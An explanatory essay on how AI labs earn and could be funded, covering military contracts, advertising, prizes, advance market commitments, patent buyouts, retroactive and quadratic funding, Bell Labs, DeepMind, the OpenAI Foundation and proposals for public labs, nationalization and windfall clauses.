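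Labs earn known but modest sums from military work. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 Anthropic put its contract at risk by refusing to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. So at least one lab was willing to lose military revenue, though the contract was small compared with its other sales.

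The usual defense of military spending is deterrence. Suppose an attack would cost a country $100 billion, and better intelligence software lowers the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8%. The software is worth $200 million a year to that country, and the would-be attacker may also be better off without a war. If the other country buys similar software and the chance returns to 1%, both have paid for nothing. The outcome depends partly on the product. Software that finds and repairs flaws in a power grid makes one country safer without threatening another, whereas software that picks targets faster may frighten the other side into arming.

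### A prediction of more secrecy and manipulation

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, expect AI to push companies toward secrets and contests. They start from Arrow's point that competition drives the price of information toward the cost of copying it. Until now, information producers could still earn something, partly because of patents and copyright and partly because useful information was hard to extract from a mass of documents. AI makes that extraction easy and can often take the unprotected ideas out of a protected work.

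The remaining ways to make money from information are to keep it secret, to get a government to pay for it, or to be large enough to exploit it better than anyone else can. Vincent and colleagues therefore expect companies to publish less of their research. They also warn of "zero-sum manipulation", such as advertising or political influence. A system that is very good at getting people to do what its owner wants would earn more than one built to serve the public, so it would attract more capital and could grow faster.

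They argue this without data, and what labs have done so far supports only part of it. Isomorphic Labs keeps its drug design engine secret, as they would expect, but OpenAI gave away its 722 mathematical manuscripts. As for manipulation, OpenAI's advertising has grown quickly, but the labs that earn most from businesses have attracted enormous amounts of capital without advertising.

Vincent and colleagues propose that researchers, journalists and other producers of information bargain with AI companies as groups. Trusted organizations would hold their members' data and negotiate the payment and the permitted uses, and competition authorities would confirm that the arrangement does not break antitrust law. A group could, for example, refuse to let a lab use its data for political persuasion. The payments would also help fund new knowledge, but they would add to the labs' costs, so a lab already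 short of money would need even more revenue.

### How much of the labs' revenue is zero-sum?

Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualized revenue of about $118 billion, based on four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue plus OpenAI's $50 billion. ChatGPT's advertising, at its Cyber Monday pace of $3 billion a year, is 2.5% of that. The companies' 2025 military contracts would add another 0.3% if each company received its full $200 million in a single year. Outsiders can therefore identify only about 3% of the combined revenue as possibly zero-sum. Some of those ads inform people and some of that military work may prevent attacks, so the share that anyone can show to be zero-sum is close to zero.

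The true amount could be much larger. Trading firms and law firms pay for tokens like any other customer, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its revenue by use. Even that breakdown could be misleading, because a hedge fund that uses Claude Code to improve its trading system would probably count as a programming customer, just like a hospital that uses it to fix its appointment software.

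## How can a buyer pay for a result that will be free to all?

A buyer can change what a lab works on by paying for discoveries that would otherwise earn the lab almost nothing. The lab in the three-project example gave its discovery project 0.1% of its computing power because it captured only 0.2% of the discovery's value. Suppose a government offered the lab another ten cents for every dollar of value its discoveries brought society. The lab could then earn up to $102 million from the discovery, so it would give that project 75% of its computing power. The government would pay about $87 million, and the total value to society would rise from $111 million to $906 million.

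No government can measure a discovery's value that precisely, so buyers rely on a price announced in advance, an auction, an expert assessment or a vote.

### Prizes

A prize sponsor describes a problem, names a sum and pays whoever solves it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed journal or a similar publication, after which mathematicians have at least two years to examine it. If they generally accept it, the institute can appoint a committee of at least three people to advise on whether to pay.

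The institute has awarded one prize so far. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the institute offered him the money in 2010. He declined it, partly because Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to the proof, would get no share (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026).

Willison puts the cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof at $6.5 million at list prices. A $1 million prize would have covered 15% of that, and a lab with a 50% chance of success would have needed a $13 million prize to break even on average. Daily Baltic estimates that the proof cost at least $10 million.

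No one knows what the next Millennium proof will cost. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He did not disclose how much computing they used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out.

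It is harder to say whether the proofs are worth more than $1 million. The Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and don't follow the equations exactly. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute wanted to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, encourage work on the hardest ones and recognize historic achievements. It was not trying to cover anyone's costs.

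A sponsor that does want to pay for research has to choose the goal and the price years ahead. Contestants have to find their own money in the meantime, and they duplicate one another's work. The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight together reportedly spent more than $100 million. In return, the sponsor doesn't need to know who is most likely to succeed, and it pays nothing for failures. The Clay Institute has paid no prize money for 26 years of failed attempts on its other problems.

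### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. It deals with a problem economists call hold-up. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can push the price down, because the company can't get that money back. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows how a promise made before the company invests can solve the problem.

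The main test was a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an organization that buys vaccines for poor countries, opened the program in 2009. It worked as follows:

1. A company committed to supply a certain number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
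2. Gavi set aside part of the $1.5 billion for that company, in proportion to its share of a projected need for 200 million doses a year.
3. The company received this money as an extra $3.50 per dose on its early sales.
4. When the money ran out, the company had to keep supplying doses at the lower price.

In 2010 the drug company GSK committed to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15% of 200 million. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, this entitled GSK to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 per dose, that money would last for about 64 million doses.

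| GSK's first contract | Doses | Price per dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the subsidy | 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| After the subsidy | 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| Whole contract | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

GSK later lowered its price to $3.05, so the true average was somewhat less.

The commitment to a yearly quantity was essential. If the fund had only added $3.50 to the price of each dose, a company with a small factory could have collected the same $225 million more slowly.

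Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that the pneumococcal vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi also bought but without an advance market commitment. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer children would have been vaccinated against pneumococcus. All three helped design the program, but Gavi's final evaluation also found that it probably increased coverage. The evaluation added that demand might have been high anyway.

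The commitment did much less for research. One vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and others were already in late trials. Gavi's evaluation found no evidence that the money sped up their development. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues that the program mostly subsidized two large companies, Pfizer and GSK. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that the two received 82% of the fund, and that shortages from 2012 to 2014 left an estimated 26 million children without access to the vaccine. MSF also thinks that Gavi could have paid less if it had known more about the companies' costs.

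Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much, because a low offer may leave children without a vaccine, while overpaying loses Gavi only the extra money. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. That percentage depends on what else Gavi could have done with the money. They accept that at least one company would probably have taken less, since both went on selling at $2.90.

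An AI lab would receive this kind of money only if it supplied the finished product. A lab that found only the drug target would need a contract with the manufacturer to get a share.

### Patent buyouts

In 1839 the French government bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and let the public use it for free. It paid Louis Daguerre a pension of 6,000 francs a year and gave 4,000 to the son of his late partner. Kremer (1997), in *Patent Buy-Outs*, proposed a general system for such purchases, with an auction to set the price:

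1. An inventor offers a patent to the government.
2. Companies submit sealed bids for it.
3. The government offers the inventor the auction price times a markup, perhaps two, because an invention is usually worth more to society than to its owner.
4. If the inventor accepts, the government usually puts the patent in the public domain. In a few cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead.

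Without those few sales, the bids would be meaningless, because companies that knew they would never have to buy could bid any amount without risk.

Suppose a patent is worth $300 million to one drug company and $280 million to another, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The first company gains $20 million if the sale goes ahead. If one auction in ten ends in a sale, its expected gain is $2 million, enough to justify spending $1 million to study the patent before bidding. If only one auction in a hundred ended in a sale, the expected gain would be $200,000 and the company would not pay for the study. But every sale leaves a patent in private hands, so the government would want only as many sales as it needs to get companies to study the patents.

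The real sales don't prevent bribery. In this example, the government pays the inventor twice the second-highest bid, or $560 million. If the inventor bribes two companies to bid $900 million each, the government pays $1.8 billion. One time in ten, an accomplice has to pay $900 million for a patent worth $300 million, so the expected loss is $60 million. The inventor can cover that from the extra $1.24 billion. Basing the price on the third-highest bid would force the inventor to find a third accomplice. Kremer acknowledges the danger of collusion.

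*Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virag, 2014) proposes basing the inventor's payment on actual sales, both while the patent is in force and after the buyout. Inventors can manipulate sales figures too, for example by secretly buying their own product, but the paper finds that in many cases the best policy still includes some form of buyout.

Kremer thought buyouts might suit drugs particularly well. Gilead paid $11 billion for Pharmasset, which was developing a hepatitis C pill. With a markup of two, governments would have paid $22 billion for the pill and taken the risk that it failed its final trials.

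Patent buyouts are less useful for AI discoveries. No one can patent a theorem, and companies would bid less for a patent that a court might cancel because no human conceived the invention.

### Subscriptions for antibiotics

Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve to slow the development of resistance to it, so the company that developed it sells very little. England's National Health Service now pays for some antibiotics by subscription, with a fee that doesn't depend on how much of the drug it uses.

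NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost, describes the first contracts to pay a fixed annual fee for a drug, however much of it hospitals use, in *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*. The contracts began in July 2022, after NICE had assessed the value of two drugs, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime with avibactam. The NHS agreed to pay £10 million a year for each, according to National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the contracts ran for three years and could be extended to ten.

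A £10 million fee works out at £20,000 per course if hospitals use 500 courses of a drug in a year, and £2,000 per course if an outbreak raises that to 5,000. The company earns the same either way, so it has no reason to encourage overuse. It also has no financial reason to supply the extra 4,500 courses, so the contracts have to guarantee supply.

In 2024 the NHS replaced the detailed assessments with a scoring system that puts each drug in one of four value bands. Fees range from £5 million to £20 million a year within a budget of £100 million, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. NHS England's tender notice, *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England*, gave a start date of April 1, 2026 for the new contracts.

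The fees are too small to pay for a new antibiotic on their own. Even the highest is £200 million over ten years, and developing a drug can cost well over £1 billion, including the cost of failures. Every country benefits if the drug exists, so each has a reason to let others pay. The scheme would work better if larger countries joined. The PASTEUR Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in 2020, proposed contracts worth up to $3 billion per drug.

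### Retroactive funding

A retroactive funder pays for work that has already proved useful. Unlike the sponsor of a prize, it doesn't have to describe the result in advance. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for this approach in 2021, reasoning that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful.

Optimism, a network that handles transactions for Ethereum, has paid people for work they had already done. Software developers and teachers apply, and a group of voters decides how to divide the money. The first round, in 2021, gave $1 million to 58 projects. The third, which ended in January 2024, gave 501 projects Optimism tokens worth about $100 million at the time.

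Investors could fund teams that can't wait for an award. Suppose a team needs $100,000 now and has a 20% chance of earning a $1 million award later. An investor who pays the $100,000 in return for 60% of any award would get back $120,000 on average.

Paying for results after the fact works only if people believe the award will come. A foundation that paid OpenAI today for the Navier–Stokes proof would get nothing it doesn't already have. The payment would be useful only if it convinced labs that similar results would earn money in future, which would probably take several rounds. When voters decide the awards, they may also favor projects they have heard of over the ones people use. In its fourth round, Optimism asked voters to choose between measures of use, such as the number of transactions, and divided the money based on their choices.

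### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses small donations to decide how to divide a large fund. Buterin and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018, before Hitzig worked at OpenAI. If n people donate c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. The donations cover part of this amount, and a government or foundation pays the rest. If 100 researchers each give $10 to an open dataset, they donate $1,000 and the dataset receives (100 × √10)², or $100,000. If one drug company gives the whole $1,000, the dataset receives only $1,000. The formula rewards broad support because public goods with many users lose the most funding when each user relies on the others to pay.

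In theory, the formula leads to exactly the right amount of funding. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the donations. An extra dollar from donor i then raises F by S/√cᵢ. If each extra dollar of funding is worth vᵢ to that donor, they keep giving until vᵢ × S/√cᵢ = 1, which means vᵢ = √cᵢ/S. These values add up to 1 across all the donors, so giving stops when one more dollar for the project would be worth a dollar to everyone combined.

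The calculation assumes that donors act independently and that the sponsor can pay whatever the formula requires. Real funds have a fixed budget and scale the payments down to fit it. They are also easy to cheat. The drug company could split its $1,000 among 100 fake accounts and raise $100,000 for its own project. Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding since 2019, checks donors' identities to prevent this. A fund can also reduce the subsidy for groups of donors who always support the same projects, but it can't easily detect real people who are paid to donate.

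### When discovery becomes cheap and fast

AI makes it much harder to set a price in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. In August, OpenAI solved ten problems for about $200 each in computing, so a prize of $1 million per problem would have paid 5,000 times the cost.

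An excessive prize doesn't make the result less valuable, but it uses money the sponsor could have spent on many other results. One remedy is to start with a small prize and raise it until someone claims it. If the prize starts at $10,000 and grows by 10% a month, a lab that needs $20,000 to solve the problem can make a profit after eight months. Waiting much longer is risky if other labs could solve the problem too, but a lab with no rivals could withhold a finished proof while the prize grew. For a cure, the harm from even an eight-month delay could outweigh the sponsor's savings. As in the reply to MSF, the sponsor should therefore risk paying too much when a result is worth far more than it costs.

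A large prize can also attract too many labs. Suppose a sponsor offers $50 million for a proof that costs each lab $6.5 million to find, and every lab that enters has an equal chance of finishing first. Seven labs will enter, since each expects to win about $7.1 million. Together they spend $45.5 million, including $39 million on finding the same proof again.

The Navier–Stokes race shows that haste can also lower the quality of the work. When Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had heard of their progress, they rushed out their results 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologized that one of their papers "can only be described as AI slop", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A sponsor could reduce the hurry by splitting the prize among everyone who finishes within, say, three months of the first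 solver.

If the cost is low and predictable, the sponsor may not need a prize. It can pay a lab for the computing and publish the results. At $1,000 per attempt, a $1 million budget would cover one attempt at each of 1,000 problems. The sponsor would pay for failed attempts too, but at that price it could afford them. This depends on labs being willing to sell access to their best models, but OpenAI used an unreleased one for the Navier–Stokes proof.

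Disputes over credit make any payment to a single winner harder to justify. Both teams relied heavily on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called them the heroes of the story. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to let him write up its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

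The Clay Mathematics Institute can divide a prize, include people who did earlier work, or pay nobody if it can't settle who deserves credit. Its rules refer to solvers and "their heirs" and don't mention AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI is the Navier–Stokes paper's named author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

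Checking and understanding a result may now cost more than finding it. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that every step was valid. But Alpöge has said the proof took up more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*), and the Clay Mathematics Institute expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

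The mathematician Terence Tao thinks much of the value of a hard problem lies in what people learn by working on it. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), he compares AI proofs to machines that lift weights for you at the gym. A sponsor who agrees with him could pay a tenth of a prize for a computer-checked proof and the rest for an explanation that other mathematicians can follow and use.

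The imbalance is greater in medicine. Suppose an AI can propose drug candidates for $1 each, one in 100 works, and a laboratory test costs $10,000. Each working candidate then costs, on average, $100 to generate and $1 million to identify through testing. A sponsor who paid for untested candidates would receive a huge number of them, nearly all useless. The sponsor should pay only for candidates that pass the test, or require a deposit with each submission.

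### Prizes for AI-made science

In November 2025, a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI and federal data. The order called for joint funding programs or prize competitions to draw companies into AI-driven research. It also called for policies on who would own inventions from experiments that AI directs, so the results won't necessarily be free.

A buyer can offer a prize on the condition that the winner shares the result, as XTX Markets, a London trading firm, has done. In 2023 it created a $10 million fund for AI mathematics, and in November 2025 it opened a new round with more than $2 million in prizes. The fund's largest award, $5 million, is for a model that reaches gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the winner must share the model publicly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July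 2025, but they kept their models private, so those models were ineligible. For a leading lab, $5 million is very little to receive for giving away its best model.

### A theorem, a drug and a dataset

Retroactive funding suits most theorems best, because a computer can check a proof cheaply but nobody knows in advance how useful the theorem will be. A foundation could wait five years, see which results other people had built on, and pay both the discoverers and those who explained the work. Large labs can afford to wait for the money, while university mathematicians would need grants or investors in the meantime. For a list of known problems that each cost a few hundred dollars to attempt, buying the computing is simpler.

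For a new drug, an advance market commitment is usually better, because the buyer pays only if the drug passes its trials. It also works when the patent is doubtful, if the contract names the developer as the supplier. The lesson of the pneumococcal program is to choose a disease that has no good treatment yet, so that the money pays for research as well as factories. A subscription suits a drug that doctors should use sparingly. A buyout is worth considering once a drug exists and has a sound patent.

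Datasets need ongoing maintenance, so a subscription suits them better than a single payment. Suppose a collection of protein measurements costs $20 million to build and $2 million a year to maintain. Governments could pay $6 million a year for five years, on condition that anyone can download the data and that independent laboratories check a sample of the measurements. Funders could use quadratic funding to help choose among many small, specialized datasets, provided that only researchers with verified identities can donate.

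## Who could fund the labs themselves?

A prize or a purchase commitment pays a lab only after it has produced something. Until then, the lab needs money for chips, staff and experiments that fail. A parent company, a foundation or a government could pay those bills directly, perhaps in return for a claim on the lab's future profit.

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, or about $190 million a day, according to Nolan. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that more than half of the company's spending in the first nine months of the year went on computing and infrastructure. Serving customers took only about 14% of total spending in the first half, so a funder who wanted the lab to develop new models without serving customers would still have to cover much of the bill.

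### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

For most of the twentieth century, American telephone customers paid for Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell and founded information theory. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones, and that its telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, another AT&T subsidiary.

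Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted return. If regulators accepted $10 million of research as a cost, AT&T could add $10 million to the bills of its customers, who had no other telephone company to switch to.

By 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people, a third of them professional scientists and engineers. AT&T paid for basic research because it expected some part of such a large business to find a use for the results, but often none did. In 1934 a government investigation found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions.

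The US government sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolizing telephone equipment. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents without royalties and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues used citations in later patents to measure how much other companies built on AT&T's inventions. These citations rose 17% in the first five years. They rose 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. In the study's published 2020 version, which compares AT&T's patents with closely matched patents from other companies, the increase in innovation was lasting.

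But innovation did not increase in telecommunications equipment. AT&T's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other manufacturers, so rivals gained little from free access to the patents. AT&T's monopoly, which had paid for the development of the transistor, also held back progress in telephones.

AT&T's business interests shaped research at Bell Labs even when the lab's funding was secure. Once the settlement barred AT&T from entering other industries, Bell Labs shifted its research toward telecommunications, where AT&T could use the discoveries. It did not cut research by much, probably because regulators still guaranteed AT&T a return.

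That security ended in 1984, when the government broke up AT&T. Later owners had to compete for customers and gradually cut basic research. In 2008 Alcatel-Lucent, which then owned Bell Labs, withdrew from basic research in materials and semiconductors, the field that had produced the transistor.

While AT&T had a monopoly, it had little reason to compete for people's attention. A lab could have the same advantage only if it had no serious rivals, and its customers would then probably pay higher prices.

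### Google's support for DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and paid for years of research that earned nothing from outside customers. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million on revenue of £266 million, and Google canceled a £1.1 billion debt that DeepMind owed it (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*).

In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, £43.8 million, but it sold only to other Google companies, as ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* points out. In its 2024 accounts, DeepMind (2025) still described its business as research and development for the rest of the Alphabet group.

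Profit means little in such an arrangement. If DeepMind spends £780 million on research and Google pays £824 million for the work, DeepMind reports a £44 million profit. If Google pays £700 million, DeepMind reports an £80 million loss on the same research.

Google's money comes mostly from advertising. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's ads rose by 8% and the price of a click rose by 4% in the third quarter of 2026, which implies about 12% more revenue from clicks. But Alphabet has committed to $1.08 trillion of future spending. If advertising revenue fell, Alphabet could cut research with no commercial use more easily than spending it had already contracted for.

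This support gave DeepMind time to work on AlphaFold before it had anything to sell, but it left Google in control. DeepMind spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined lab now builds Gemini.

In August, Pichai and Hassabis announced further changes at DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive and Jeff Dean, a longtime leader of Google's AI research, left the company, according to IT-Times' *Google ordnet KI-Sparte neu* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the new leaders will spend less on science.

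When a lab has a rich parent company, the pressure to make money from people's attention shifts from the lab to the parent. DeepMind doesn't have to sell ads to pay its researchers, because Google sells ads in search and on YouTube. Google also decides whether to put ads in Gemini, and that decision doesn't have to depend on what DeepMind's research costs.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI first tried to fund itself with donations. Its founders announced $1 billion of pledges in 2015, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million, less than Anthropic now spends in a day. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors.

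The money now flows the other way, from the company to the nonprofit. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares.

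Very little of this was cash, which is one of the criticisms in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, and about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but that rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

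The OpenAI Foundation's grants have since grown quickly. In spring 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This would include the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, children's safety and the testing of AI models. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

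In September it announced more than $125 million of grants for public health data. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, argue that AI can advance parts of mathematics without new data, while many medical breakthroughs will need new measurements. They say some valuable datasets may never exist because "no individual institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them". This is Arrow's argument about research, applied to data, and three of the projects illustrate it:

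- OpenADMET will measure how small molecules move through the body and run open competitions to predict it. Every drug company would benefit, since drug candidates often fail because this movement is hard to predict.
- CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs. The company that owns such a file has little use for it, but the file could save a competitor from repeating an expensive mistake.
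- The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of hundreds of tumors, and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them. Designers of personalized cancer vaccines now have to predict much of this.

The money goes to universities and nonprofits, so it doesn't pay for OpenAI's research or reduce the company's need for revenue. The recipients have no reason to build a product that holds attention, but the foundation has a financial interest in one. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the foundation's stake becomes more valuable as the company succeeds. If advertising in ChatGPT raised OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth $2.6 billion more, over 20 times what it is spending on health data.

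The foundation has the power to restrain the company. It appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. But the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

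A fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the foundation's future grants. The $25 billion commitment is 15% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025, so it could keep that promise even if its stake lost most of its value, provided it could find buyers for the shares.

### Public labs and public computing

Some governments already pay for AI models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model whose parameters, training code and data sources are all public. It was well behind the leading commercial models, but far cheaper. Training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $18 million, which Anthropic spends in a little over two hours.

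Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which only tens of thousands of Swiss people speak. A company would struggle to make money from a model for so few customers. Spain and Singapore also have public AI labs, and both have built models for languages that American companies tend to neglect.

Other programs provide computing power and let researchers decide how to use it. The European Union and its partners share the cost of supercomputers through a program called EuroHPC. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024. A government task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year.

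That would not pay for a frontier lab, but it could pay for a lot of science. If a lab sold access to a strong enough model, $430 million would buy 430,000 attempts at open mathematics problems at $1,000 each. That is over 100 times as many attempts as OpenAI made before its October release.

Public funding removes the need to sell ads, but it ends when politicians change their minds. In 1993, Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug miles of tunnel. A half-finished AI model would be worth even less than that unfinished tunnel, because other labs would soon overtake it. If a public lab publishes its models as it goes, others can still use them after the funding ends.

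### Nationalizing labs that fail

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the government take over the labs if investors abandon them, rather than let them disappear. They argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the labs may never make a lasting profit, because training is expensive and competitors soon catch up.

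They would split each company in two. Researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The data centers would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated prices, much like public water or electricity companies. The labs would stop taking money from advertisers and stop repeating one another's training runs to impress investors. Executives and investors would get no special payout, and salaries would fall toward those of other public employees.

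Schneier and Sanders compare this with the $200 billion a year that Congress already spends on research and development. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $164 billion a year, or 82% of that amount. If their customers stayed, taxpayers would cover only the operating losses of about $56 billion a year, almost all of it OpenAI's. That is still more than the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research. The cost would be lower if the public labs trained fewer models, and higher if customers left.

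Schneier and Sanders doubt that AI companies can make money even if training costs nothing, but their essay appeared before Anthropic published its accounts. Anthropic's customers pay far more than its models cost to run. That makes a collapse less likely, though it could still happen if prices fell sharply or a rival took those customers.

Timing is another difficulty. By the time investors abandoned a lab, its best researchers might already have left for Google or Meta, which could pay far more than the civil service, and the government would then own data centers and some aging models.

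Several commenters on Schneier's website objected that they did not trust the government to use AI for the public good. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over mass surveillance illustrates the concern. A private lab could refuse the work and risk losing a contract, but a government agency would find refusing much harder. Public ownership would remove the motive to sell users' attention to advertisers, but it could create a motive to use the models to influence voters, unless Congress prevented it.

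### The Windfall Clause and public wealth funds

Society could also leave the labs in private hands and claim part of their profit. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. A company already earning them would be much harder to persuade.

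The clause measures profit against the world's annual economic output, now about $120 trillion. Suppose a company must give away 1% of the part of its profit that falls between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any profit above that.

| Yearly profit | Payment at 1% | Payment at 20% | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | none | none | none |
| $130 billion | $0.1 billion | none | $0.1 billion |
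| $2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $160 billion | $170.8 billion |

The Windfall Clause is a way to share the gains if AI makes a company extremely rich. Alphabet made a profit of about $130 billion in 2025, and even it would pay only about $100 million under the clause. The clause provides almost nothing while the labs are losing money, and it leaves them free to earn their profit from attention.

Labs can also drop promises like this. When OpenAI first took money from investors, it capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The 2025 restructuring replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares, just as very large profits were becoming easier to imagine. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to change.

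A public wealth fund would own shares on behalf of citizens. Alaska has invested part of its oil income in such a fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. Schneier and Sanders mention proposals for the federal government to acquire stock in AI companies and create a national version of Alaska's fund. The government took a similar stake in August 2025, when it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

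Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in its stock market listing. A 10% stake at the lower figure would be worth $150 billion. If the fund holding it paid out 4% a year, it would provide $6 billion annually, enough for a large research program.

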